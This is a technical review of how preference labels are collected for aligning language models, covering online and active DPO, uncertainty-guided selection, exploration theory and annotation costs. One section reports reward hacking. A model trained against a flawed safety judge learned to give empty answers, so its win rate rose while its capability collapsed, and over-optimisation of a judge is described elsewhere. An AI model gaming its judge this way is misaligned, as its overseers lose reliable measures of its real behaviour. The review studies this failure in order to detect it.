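| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 million | 39,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 million | 250,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

The last row shows that online collection has no guaranteed saving when the reference model already covers the good answers. It doesn't show that offline collection is better there, because the offline figures are lower bounds on the data needed and the online figures are upper bounds. Fresh responses leave the $1/n$ rate from the theory of fixed designs unchanged but remove $C$ from the constant in front of it, which matters a great deal only if $C$ is large.

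The result assumes fixed features and, like Han and colleagues' theory, realisability. If the judge's preferences differ from the true rewards, the model converges to the judge's preferences. The result also requires that the best model's responses vary along every feature direction and that coverage worsens in a regular way with distance. The formulas can't predict an actual saving, because a language model's features change during training and nobody has measured $C$ for a language model in these experiments.

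In theory, a well-chosen fixed design removes the coverage problem. Kim and colleagues draw half of each batch from the current model and half from a design computed before training. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels needed no longer depends on $C$. However, computing the design requires a calculation over all possible responses to every prompt, and their language-model experiments don't use it.

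Other theoretical results differ on how much the sampling method matters. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that, if every update finds the exact optimum, the total reward lost by always taking online DPO's top-ranked answer stays bounded however many rounds follow. Under that assumption, plain sampling from the current model is enough in the long run. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi et al., 2025) proposes a sampler with quadratic convergence, meaning that the error after each round is proportional to the square of the previous error. A version for language models beat ordinary DPO by more than 7.4% on Safe-RLHF, a safety dataset. Both results can be true, because total loss can be bounded even when early progress is slow.

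### Fresh responses in practice

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, introduced online DPO with a language model as the judge. They trained an extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2 and had a large version label the pairs. On summaries, human raters preferred the online DPO model in 64% of comparisons and the offline one in 8%, with ties in the rest. They preferred the online model in 59% of comparisons on helpfulness and 60% on harmlessness, and the offline model in 20% and 4%. Online IPO also beat offline IPO on summaries, 65% to 4%.

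The offline model learned from human labels on old responses, and the online model from PaLM 2's labels on fresh ones. The result depended heavily on which version of PaLM 2 gave the labels. According to Gemini Pro, the online model won 82% of its comparisons with the offline model when the large PaLM 2 labelled the responses, but only 36% when the extra-small one did.

The learning curves don't show a saving in labels either. Offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply at around 3,500 steps, and online DPO overtook it after about 4,000. With batches of 128, the online run had by then used about 512,000 new labels, while the offline run kept reusing its fixed dataset. Online DPO reached a higher win rate, but only a model could supply labels at that rate. Guo and colleagues estimate that a visible change in behaviour takes about 256,000 samples, far more than a single user could provide. Pan and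 colleagues describe a less demanding compromise, in which the current model writes one batch of responses before training and the developer mixes them with older data.

Kim and colleagues give a cleaner comparison, because they used the same reward model to label the pairs for both methods. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, either on new responses it wrote in each of five rounds or on five passes through the responses from the first round. Over five runs, the online model kept improving, while the offline one stalled and sometimes got worse after the first pass. But the online model also received five times as many labels.

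When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on UltraFeedback prompts, three passes of offline DPO raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 41.3%. Online DPO reached 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three, so it overtook offline DPO only after labelling new responses a second time. On six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, the final offline and online models averaged 70.4 and 70.2, compared with 68.7 before training.

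Online DPO also needs to keep the original reference model throughout. If each round uses the latest model as its reference, the reward is counted again each time, so three rounds with $\beta = 0.1$ in theory produce the same model as one round with $\beta = 0.033$. After many rounds, the model gives only its highest-scoring answer. Kim and colleagues saw a mild decline of this kind in REBEL, a related method that does update its reference. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and was 42.9% by the fifth.

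### Random and selected pairs with the same number of labels

Unlike these experiments, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests selection by adding it to online DPO and keeping everything else the same. In each step, the current model writes several responses to each prompt in a batch. One version picks pairs at random, and the other uses APL's combined rule, which ranks by entropy and then by difference in implicit reward. A judge labels the chosen pairs, and DPO updates the model.

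The models were Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each task used 10,000 examples from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of Anthropic's dialogue data (HH-RLHF) and from UltraFeedback. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model based on DeBERTa to GPT-5. They also included Skywork, a stronger reward model, and Beaver, a reward model for safety. Every run lasted 625 steps in batches of 64 and used each labelled pair four times, so it used about 10,000 labels.

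Win rates are against the model before DPO, and the same judge provided the training labels and assessed the win rates. Capability is the average accuracy on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, and the table gives its change in percentage points. All figures are means and standard deviations over three runs.

| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Capability, random | Capability, selected |
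|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 55% ± 20 | 76% ± 20 | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 79% ± 32 | 97% ± 0.4 | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85% ± 1 | 66% ± 1 | +0.48 ± 0.30 | +0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 62% ± 1 | 64% ± 2 | +0.56 ± 0.68 | −0.58 ± 0.45 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 81% ± 2 | 44% ± 34 | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
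| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 43% ± 22 | 62% ± 7 | −9.44 ± 15.78 | −9.50 ± 14.57 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 55% ± 0.1 | 49% ± 1 | +0.09 ± 0.10 | +0.05 ± 0.03 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that selection gives no consistent advantage in win rate. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, and selection in the other 10. With judges from the GPT-5 family, random choice won all six comparisons by 3 to 19 points, and several of these leads are far larger than the variation between runs. On UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B with selected pairs had win rates of 49% to 52%, so it was barely better than its starting point after about 10,000 labels.

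DPO's weights may explain why. A rule that picks the pairs with the largest reward differences could select mostly pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently, and their labels would hardly change it. Muldrew and colleagues avoided this by restarting training in every round, while Oh and colleagues continued from the current model. They didn't report the weights or the share of selected pairs that the model had ranked wrongly, so this explanation is a guess.

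Selection also took much longer. One cycle of collecting data and updating the model took 181 seconds with APL and 9 seconds with random choice on the same type of processor, a 20.2-fold difference. The extra time comes from generating and scoring a larger pool of responses. Another implementation or a smaller pool could reduce the ratio, and three minutes per cycle may be acceptable if people provide the labels. The delay is hard to justify with an automated judge that answers in seconds.

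### Collapse on Gemma-2B

Selection had its clearest benefit on Gemma-2B in the harmlessness task. With the Beaver judge, capability fell by 9.55 points on average under random choice and stayed level under selection. The random-choice runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.90, which is consistent with one run losing about 28 points and two hardly changing. With the DeBERTa judge, capability again fell under random choice but not under selection.

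Oh and colleagues suggest that selection reduces variance when training is fragile. Three runs are not much evidence for this. If each run had a one-in-three chance of collapsing, there would still be a 30% chance that none of the three collapsed. Some of their UltraFeedback results also count against the suggestion. With the DeBERTa judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.42 points with selected pairs and gained 1.11 with random ones. With the Skywork judge, both methods had large losses on Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B. Overall, average capability fell by more than 9 points in six of the 27 combinations with random pairs and in three with selected pairs. A developer worried about collapse could use less compute by running several seeds, or by stopping training when benchmark scores fall.

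### Rising win rates and falling capability

One of the Gemma-2B runs with the Beaver judge shows how a model can win more comparisons as it gets worse. Oh and colleagues followed the model's responses to 16 prompts in that run.

| Training step | Average length in characters | Empty responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 0 of 16 | 50% |
| 100 | 97 | 1 of 16 | not reported |
| 200 | 59 | 10 of 16 | not reported |
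| 300 | 4 | 15 of 16 | not reported |
| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 | above 70% |

An empty response can't contain anything harmful, and the safety judge evidently preferred it to many of the starting model's answers. DPO then made short and empty responses more likely. Because the data came from the current model, the next batch contained more of them, and the labels reinforced the change. A fixed dataset would probably have contained few empty responses to reward. Better coverage therefore has a drawback when the judge is flawed, since online collection also finds the responses that the judge wrongly prefers.

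In another failure, Llama-3.2-3B, after training with the DeBERTa judge, answered a question about what naphthalene does with a remark about a presidential election. The win rate couldn't reveal the problem because the judge made the same mistakes in evaluation as in training. Guo and colleagues reduced this risk by labelling with PaLM 2 and evaluating with Gemini Pro and human raters.

A learning curve based only on win rate would show the Gemma-2B run as a success, with a gain of more than 20 points. If methods were compared by how many labels they needed to reach a given win rate, one that found the judge's weakness after 5,000 labels would appear twice as sample-efficient as one that found it after 10,000. Any claimed saving in labels therefore needs a second curve, measured with a judge not used in training or with tests that have known answers.

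*Rubric Dropout* (2026) contains such a pair of curves for reinforcement learning against written marking criteria. On medical questions, the training judge's score and an independent score rose together until about step 240. The independent score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A developer who watched only the training judge's score would have continued to step 600 and ended up with a worse model than at step 240.

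An imperfect judge doesn't always cause such a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same constant to every true reward, which makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking of responses perfect. The damage depends on whether the judge's errors favour something that training can easily produce more of, such as silence. This may be why training collapsed with DeBERTa but not with GPT-5 judges in these experiments, although Skywork, also a strong reward model, had several collapses on UltraFeedback. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining a reward model on new human labels slows over-optimisation, but the benefit shrinks with each round.

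The capability measure can also miss damage. When IPO broke a model on InfoMax's pairs, the model's TruthfulQA score still rose. A model that writes nothing may also keep a reasonable score on multiple-choice tests. A stable score therefore rules out some kinds of damage but doesn't show that the model still gives useful answers.

### Are the model's own responses already informative?

Oh and colleagues attribute their result to the quality of the pool. They argue that modern models learn so much before preference training that their own responses already provide a strong signal, and that responses chosen at random are varied enough. The coverage theory of Kim and colleagues supports part of this. Once the model is close to the best one, new responses cover what matters, leaving little for a selection rule to correct.

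Responses close to the model can still be uninformative, however. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) sampled 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts and found that every starting model it tested gave its own responses a higher probability than the responses in the dataset. This confirms that a model's own responses are typical of it, but two typical responses may be so alike that the model learns nothing from a label on them.

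In the experiment by Xiao, Ye and colleagues with 400 responses per prompt, the choice of rejected response changed the win rate by more than 20 points. This suggests that some pairs from a model's own responses are considerably better than others, although finding the right rejected response required a reward model to score the whole pool. APL uses only the model's own implicit rewards, so its failure may be due to its selection rule rather than the pool of responses.

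A test that Oh and colleagues didn't run could separate these explanations. A strong judge would score every response in the pool, and the experimenter would train one model on pairs with a moderate quality gap and another on random pairs. If the two models performed equally well, selecting pairs would not help in this setting. If the first did better, the problem would be to find such pairs without scoring every response.

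They also report most results only at the end of training, after about 10,000 labels. APL's original gains came with at most 768 labels, where the learning curve was still steep. A selection rule that speeds up early learning could show no benefit once both curves have flattened, so the experiment provides little evidence about very small budgets. This doesn't explain APL's results with the GPT-5 judges, where selected pairs clearly did worse than random ones at the end of training.

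Supervised fine-tuning before DPO may have reduced the room for improvement. Every model first trained on the preferred responses from its 10,000 examples, so both versions had already benefited from preference judgements not counted in the label budget.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection rule, on two datasets and on models of at most 7 billion parameters. Results might differ for larger models, where selection could have even less room to help. The choice of rule is a more serious limit, because neither part of APL measures model uncertainty, so the null result doesn't extend to rules that estimate it with an ensemble.

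## Google DeepMind's comparison of offline, online and uncertainty-guided collection

APL's selection rule, which ignores model uncertainty, gave online DPO no consistent gain. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested a rule that selects pairs by model uncertainty. It compared these pairs with random pairs of equally recent responses, and compared both with offline training. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the uncertainty-guided method matched offline training on 200,000. All four methods in the comparison fit a reward model to the labels and then train the language model against it by reinforcement learning, rather than using DPO.

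### Four methods with one label per prompt

All four methods start from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, which has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They work through up to 200,000 different prompts in batches of 64 and collect one label per prompt. The prompts cover many tasks, including writing, coding, summarisation and maths.

| Method | Source of the responses | Pair sent for labelling | Reward model |
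|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Two random responses | Fitted to all the labels before the language model trains |
| Periodic | Latest model, replaced every 25,600 labels | Two random responses | Refitted from scratch each time |
| Online | Current model, updated every 64 labels | Two random responses out of 16 | Updated every 64 labels |
| Uncertainty-guided | Current model, updated every 64 labels | The most informative pair out of 16 responses | Updated every 64 labels, with an ensemble |

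The reward models start from the same Gemma network with a new, randomly initialised output layer, so they begin with no training on preference data. The ensemble in ActiveUltraFeedback, by contrast, was built on an already trained reward model.

The labels come from a simulator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scores both responses, converts the scores into a Bradley-Terry probability and picks the winner at random with that probability, so the lower-scoring response sometimes wins. This is closer to human annotation than a judge that always gives the same answer. But the labels contain only the noise that a Bradley-Terry reward model assumes, with no careless errors and no groups of annotators who want different things.

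The same simulator evaluates each trained model by comparing its answers with the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts and averaging the probabilities that the trained model wins. Asghari and colleagues used no second judge and no benchmark with known answers, so their curves can't show whether a method was faster at learning to write better answers or at learning the simulator's quirks.

### Pairs that divide the ensemble

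Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. To choose one, the uncertainty-guided method asks 100 ensemble members for the probability that the first response would win, and picks the pair on which their answers vary the most:

$$\max_{A,B}\; \mathrm{Var}_{z}\left[\,p_z(A \succ B)\,\right], \qquad z = 1, \dots, 100$$

Each ensemble member adds the outputs of two small networks to the reward model's score, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the labels. Where there are enough labels, the trained network learns to cancel the random one, so the members' scores differ mainly where labels are sparse. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters. It is used only to choose pairs, and the language model trains on the main reward model's score.

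The variance separates doubt that a label can remove from doubt that it can't. If $\bar p$ is the members' average prediction, the total uncertainty about the label splits exactly into two parts:

$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[p_z(1-p_z)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_z\left[p_z\right]$$

The first part is the noise that would remain even if we knew which member was right, and the second is model uncertainty. In the invented examples below, three pairs look evenly matched on average, but only one is worth labelling.

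| Members' predictions for A | Average | Remaining noise | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half say 40%, half say 60% | 50% | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Half say 10%, half say 90% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| All say 95% | 95% | 0.05 | 0 |

Asghari and colleagues illustrate the rule with a prompt that asks whether a comment about water intake is positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was two ways of saying "positive", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "neutral". The example comes from the initial ensemble, before it was trained on any labels, so at that stage the rule mainly avoids near-duplicates. Later it also avoids pairs whose winner is already clear from the labels.

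InfoMax follows nearly the same principle, but its pairs were among the worst for DPO. InfoMax chose from the responses of 30 models and kept selecting those from small, erratic models, whereas here the current model writes all 16 responses. The labels are also used differently. DPO trains the language model directly on the selected pair, while here the label first improves a reward model, which then supplies other pairs to train the language model.

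### The affirmative nudge

For a response $Y$ compared with $Y'$, the language model's training signal is

$$p(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where $p$ is the reward model's prediction. A positive signal makes $Y$ more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Each pair enters the update in both orders. If the better response has a 70% chance of winning and $\varepsilon$ is zero, it gets a signal of +0.2 and the other gets −0.2. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a value chosen here for illustration, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15.

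This small constant, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, made long online runs possible. Without it, performance rose and then collapsed. Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse, or lowering the learning rate to delay it, gave worse results than the nudge.

The constant may help because the model samples only from its five most likely tokens at each step. Adding the same amount to every signal therefore moves probability towards those tokens and away from the unlikely ones. This may keep the text from degenerating, but the paper doesn't test the explanation. If the model sampled from its full distribution, the constant would have no effect on average in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, because the model can't make all its responses more likely at once.

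The penalty for drifting may also have made collapse more likely. All four methods measure drift from a moving average of the language model's own recent parameters rather than from a fixed reference model. The average moves with the model, so the penalty does not keep the model close to its starting point over a long run.

### The gain from going online and the gain from selection

The tenfold saving comes from comparing how many labels the offline and uncertainty-guided models needed to reach similar measured performance. With 200,000 labels, the offline model still performed worse than the uncertainty-guided model did with 20,000. Asghari and colleagues put the savings in earlier work, which used a narrower range of prompts, at two to five times.

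Google DeepMind also plots the periodic and online curves but doesn't report how many labels each step saves. The Weekly Salt's review of the paper, in *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, interprets the plots as showing that periodic and plain online training help but don't close the gap. Both going online and selecting pairs therefore contribute. Because the two savings multiply, a hypothetical threefold saving from going online would leave a little over threefold for selection.

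The periodic method is identical to the offline method for its first 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, so it can't have contributed to the comparison at 20,000 labels. After that, it gives the cleanest evidence on the effect of fresh responses, because it differs from the offline method only in which model writes the responses.

The step from offline to online changes much more:

- Offline training updates the language model on random pairs of its responses. Online training adds the pair that the reward model scores highest and lowest out of 16.
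- After each batch of labels, online training also updates the language model on 64 further prompts without collecting any labels for them.
- Only the two online methods use the nudge.

The offline method does benefit from checkpoint selection, since its final model is the one of many checkpoints that performs best on a separate set of prompts. The gap between the offline and online curves still reflects differences in the whole training procedure, not just the benefit of fresh responses.

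The last comparison, between online and uncertainty-guided collection, is better controlled. Both methods sample 16 responses from the current model, update at the same pace and use the nudge. The uncertainty-guided reward model has a larger output network, but Asghari and colleagues found that this network didn't help the other methods. However, the language model also trains on the labelled pair, so some of the benefit may come from training on two clearly different responses, regardless of how informative the label is.

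This is the strongest evidence so far that selection can add to the benefit of fresh responses, and it extends the team's earlier work. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates greatly reduced the number of queries needed, but they improved only the reward model and left the language model fixed. The best selection rule in that study, double Thompson sampling, did worse than random choice when Melikidze and colleagues used it to collect pairs for DPO.

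### Training without a reward model

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the language model directly from the labels, as online DPO and ActiveDPO do. Their best attempt beat offline training but performed much worse than online training with a reward model.

With a reward model, a label can affect training beyond the pair it belongs to. In DPO, a label affects the language model only through that pair. In the online method, each label improves a reward model that then scores responses no one has compared, so at most a quarter of the pairs in each language-model update are labelled, and the rest require computation but no annotation.

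*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* proves that online DPO and online RLHF produce the same sequence of models if every update finds the exact optimum over the same set of policies, so in theory the reward model shouldn't matter. Real training only approximates that optimum, taking a few gradient steps on a few responses, and the gap that Asghari and colleagues measured must come from this approximation.

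The result gives reason for caution about DPO-type methods but doesn't settle how well they can perform. The paper doesn't name the loss used in its best attempt, and a team that has spent most of its effort on reward models may not have found the best settings for the alternative. The paper also doesn't separately test IPO or SimPO, or test DPO on pairs that an uncertainty-aware reward model has chosen and partly labelled.

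Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, tested that last combination. The current model generates 20 responses to each prompt, and each member of a reward-model ensemble selects the one it scores highest. If the selections are split, a separate reward model standing in for the annotator labels a pair. If they mostly agree, the ensemble labels a pair itself, which uses no annotation budget. DPO then trains on both kinds of pair, while the ensemble trains only on the stand-in annotator's labels. A second filter removes pairs in which the ensemble members rate both responses as about equally likely to be preferred.

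The table compares AERO with ordinary online DPO and with SEA, an earlier method that also combines an ensemble with DPO. It gives final length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the number of paid labels in brackets.

| Starting model | Before training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 8.1% | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 10.1% | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
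| Llama-3-8B instruct | 29.7% | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

On the 8-billion-parameter model, AERO reached 40.6% with 6,600 labels, about a sixth of the number online DPO took to reach 40.5%. SEA reached the same level with 9,300 labels, so most of the reduction in labels comes from what AERO and SEA share. The exact ratio is unreliable because these are single runs and online DPO's curve was nearly flat by the time it reached 40.5%.

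To isolate the effect of selection, Singhal and colleagues compared routing by disagreement with assigning the same share of paid labels to prompts at random. Over three runs on the smallest model, routing by disagreement had the higher average win rate at every label budget tested. DPO can therefore benefit from selection guided by a reward model. The experiment doesn't show whether such selection closes the gap that Asghari and colleagues found, because it includes no reinforcement-learning method. It also doesn't cover IPO or SimPO, and its simulated annotator never made a random error.

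### The projected thousandfold gain

From their curves, Asghari and colleagues project that the uncertainty-guided method would need one million labels to match offline training on one billion. They fit each curve with

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ labels, $a$ is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%, and $b$ sets how fast it approaches 100%. To find the number of offline labels $m$ that matches $n$ uncertainty-guided ones, set the two win rates equal and solve for $m$:

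$$m = a_{\text{off}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{unc}}}\right)^{k}, \qquad k = \frac{b_{\text{unc}}}{b_{\text{off}}}$$

The gain $m/n$ therefore grows as $n^{k-1}$. The two comparisons that the paper quotes are enough to estimate $k$. Going from 20,000 to one million labels multiplies $n$ by 50, and going from 200,000 to one billion multiplies $m$ by 5,000, so

$$k \approx \frac{\log 5{,}000}{\log 50} \approx 2.2$$

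The uncertainty-guided exponent is thus about 2.2 times the offline one, and each doubling of the labels multiplies the gain by about 2.3.

| Uncertainty-guided labels | Matching offline labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2,800 | 2,800 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 10 |
| 200,000 | 30 million | 150 |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 150 billion | 15,000 |

Only the second row comes from a direct comparison. The offline curve ends at 200,000 labels, so the one billion in the fourth row is an extrapolation to 5,000 times that number. The one million uncertainty-guided labels are also five times the number of prompts in the experiment.

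An extrapolation this long magnifies small errors in the slope. If the offline curve passes through the right point at 200,000 labels but its true exponent is 10% higher than the fitted one, offline training would need 460 million labels instead of a billion. If the exponent were 10% lower, it would need 2.6 billion, and if it were 50% higher, only 58 million, for a 58-fold gain.

The tenfold figure is much more reliable. The paper's main plot covers win rates from about 60% to 80% and label counts from 10,000 to one billion, so a curve that crossed the whole plot would rise by four points for every tenfold increase in labels. On such a curve, a one-point error in the win rate would change the label requirement by a factor of 1.8, and only an error of about four points would erase a tenfold saving. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of an average probability is at most 1.6 points.

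The formula also can't hold for very small or very large $n$. It puts the win rate below 50% when $n$ is smaller than $a$, although an untrained model ties with itself at 50%. As $n$ grows, every curve approaches 100%, which under Bradley-Terry requires the lead in reward to grow without limit. A 9-billion-parameter model will stop improving at some point, and if the offline method levelled off at a lower win rate, no number of offline labels would bring it up to the other curve.

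The gain could plausibly grow somewhat as a model improves, because comparisons between the starting model's responses become less informative about the improved model's own responses. But in the coverage theory of Kim and colleagues, the advantage of fresh responses grows only up to a limit. With the values used earlier for that theory, a coverage of 10,000 and a distance of 5, online collection never reduces the data needed by more than a factor of 400, however precise the model has to be.

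### What theory predicts about exploration

Theorists measure online methods by regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over $T$ rounds of labelling. A method may achieve low regret without deliberate exploration. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that regret grows only as $\log T$ if each round compares a response from the policy that looks best so far with one from the reference model. The KL penalty makes this possible because it ensures that the best policy keeps some probability on every response the reference model can give. However, for rewards between 0 and 1, the bound contains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$, so a better way of choosing pairs could still reduce regret substantially.

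Exploration methods usually use optimism, which means giving a response the highest reward that the data still allow so that the model tries it. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that optimism can lead a method to compare the wrong pairs. In their first example, response A has a reward of 1, B and C have a reward of 0, and the starting policy produces each a third of the time. The VPO method draws two responses from its current policy, labels them, and updates the policy with a bonus for uncertainty relative to a fixed policy.

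The first pair leaves out A four times in nine. The method then has no data on how B and C compare with A, so optimism gives at least one of them the highest possible reward and A the lowest. If the highest possible reward is 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the new policy produces A less than once in 20,000 draws. The method keeps comparing B with C, and no label on that pair can correct the mistake. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays at least 0.5 short of the best one for about 11,000 rounds.

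The method measures uncertainty about one comparison but collects a label for another. The rule of Asghari and colleagues avoids this mismatch because it measures disagreement about the same pair it sends for labelling. Sampling 16 responses also helps, since in the same example the first 16 draws would all miss A only 0.15% of the time. But the rule doesn't account for the quality of either response, so it can still select two mediocre answers for labelling when their order hardly matters for the policy.

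Comparing every new response with one from the reference model can fail when the reference model is poor. In Li and Yan's second example, the reference model nearly always gives a bad answer. Both of the better answers beat it almost every time, so the labels don't show which of the two is better. Li and Yan's method compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measures uncertainty relative to the current policy when it updates. Both responses improve as training continues, which keeps the labels informative.

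They prove that the regret of this method grows as

$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

The average shortfall per round therefore falls as $T^{-1/(\beta+2)}$. Halving it takes about 4.3 times as many labels when $\beta = 0.1$ and eight times as many when $\beta = 1$. Earlier optimistic methods had a better rate, with the total shortfall growing as $\sqrt{T}$, but their bounds included a factor that grows exponentially in the largest reward divided by $\beta$. In Li and Yan's bound, the other factors grow only polynomially. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factor requires the slower rate.

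Other methods address the same problem. *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* also gives a sample-complexity guarantee polynomial in the reward range. This matters most for questions with one correct answer, where one response wins almost every comparison. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a bonus to online DPO for directions that past comparisons cover poorly.

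These results make it plausible that exploration can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but they don't predict a gain that grows as a power of the number of labels. Li and Yan's proof covers a single prompt with a fixed list of possible responses. Their bound grows with the square of the length of that list, which for a language model would contain every possible text.

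## From learning curves to annotation cost

A method that needs fewer labels saves the developer the price of those labels, minus the extra cost of choosing which pairs to label. Learning curves usually show neither amount because their horizontal axis counts only pairs. Such a method can still cost more overall if labels are cheap and selection is expensive.

### A cost formula

Suppose a developer collects $n$ preference pairs, one for each prompt. The total cost is

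$$C = n\,(\ell\, c_{\text{label}} + m\, c_{\text{gen}} + c_{\text{sel}} + c_{\text{train}}) + F$$

Each pair needs $\ell$ judgements at $c_{\text{label}}$ each, and each prompt needs $m$ candidate responses at $c_{\text{gen}}$ each. Running the selection rule costs $c_{\text{sel}}$ per pair and training costs $c_{\text{train}}$. The fixed cost $F$ covers work that doesn't depend on the number of pairs, such as tuning the selection rule.

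Random choice needs two responses per prompt and no selection rule. Active selection lowers $n$ but raises $m$ and $c_{\text{sel}}$. Suppose random choice needs $S$ times as many pairs to reach the same performance. Leaving out training and $F$, selection is cheaper when

$$\ell\, c_{\text{label}} > \frac{(m-2S)\,c_{\text{gen}} + c_{\text{sel}}}{S-1}$$

The right-hand side divides the extra computation for each selected pair by the number of labelled pairs it makes unnecessary.

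### What people and models charge for a label

Published annotation prices are based on very different kinds of evidence. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) applied Google Cloud's annotation rate of about 11 cents per 50 words to a 304-word example. Its price for model annotation covers two judgements, with the order of the responses reversed for the second. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) gives rough price ranges for annotating an example of any kind. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated 2026) gives order-of-magnitude prices for preference data. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people and GPT-5.2 labelled TikTok comments for hate speech. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimated the human price from crowdworkers' pay and the model price from token counts.

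| Source | Human label | Model label |
|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | 67 cents | 6 cents |
| *Balancing the Budget* | 50 cents to $1 | 0.1 to 1 cent |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt | under 1 cent |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | 8.3 cents | 0.1 cents |
| Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 | 1.0 or 1.9 cents, including generation |

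The TikTok price is low because the task is short. At the study's rate of £9 (about $12) an hour, 8.3 cents pays for 25 seconds of work, while $1.30 would pay for six and a half minutes. Comparing two long answers takes somewhere between those two times, or longer if the annotator has to check facts.

The $1.30 is also an estimate. Banerjee and colleagues divided at least $60,000 in pay by the size of a 2022 dataset in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers. Those workers wrote the dialogues and judged the responses, so judging alone may cost less. Prices from $1.00 to $1.60 led to the same conclusions.

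Expert labels cost more partly because several people label each pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) required three to five independent annotators per pair, who needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for code. Even at the crowdworker price, each pair would cost $3.90 to $6.50.

The price of a model's label depends on how many times the developer queries the model for each pair. Banerjee and colleagues sampled 32 votes from Qwen-3-32B on each pair and took the majority. Judging accounted for more than 98% of the cost of their synthetic helpfulness data, and a single vote would have cost about 0.03 cents.

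### A break-even price for ActiveUltraFeedback

One example is the sixfold saving reported for ActiveUltraFeedback. Melikidze and colleagues estimate that, for the roughly 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, generating responses took 600 GPU-hours, judging them took another 600, and running the active-learning loop took 32. With 30 responses per prompt, that averages 1.2 GPU-seconds to generate each response and 1.2 to judge it. The loop added 1.9 GPU-seconds per prompt.

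We can use these figures to estimate the cost of 60,000 random pairs and of the 10,000 selected pairs that matched them. Melikidze and colleagues don't make this calculation.

| GPU-hours | 60,000 random pairs | 10,000 selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Generating responses | 40 | 100 |
| Judging | 40 | 7 |
| Selection loop | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 112 |

With this judge, selection uses a sixth as many labels as random choice but 40% more computation. It needs 300,000 responses rather than 120,000 because a model must write all the candidates before selection can compare them.

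If people provide the labels, the judging row no longer applies. Selection then needs 65 more GPU-hours and avoids 50,000 labels. At $3 per GPU-hour, the extra computation costs $196, so selection breaks even when a label costs about 0.4 cents. At $1.30 per label, it would save nearly $65,000.

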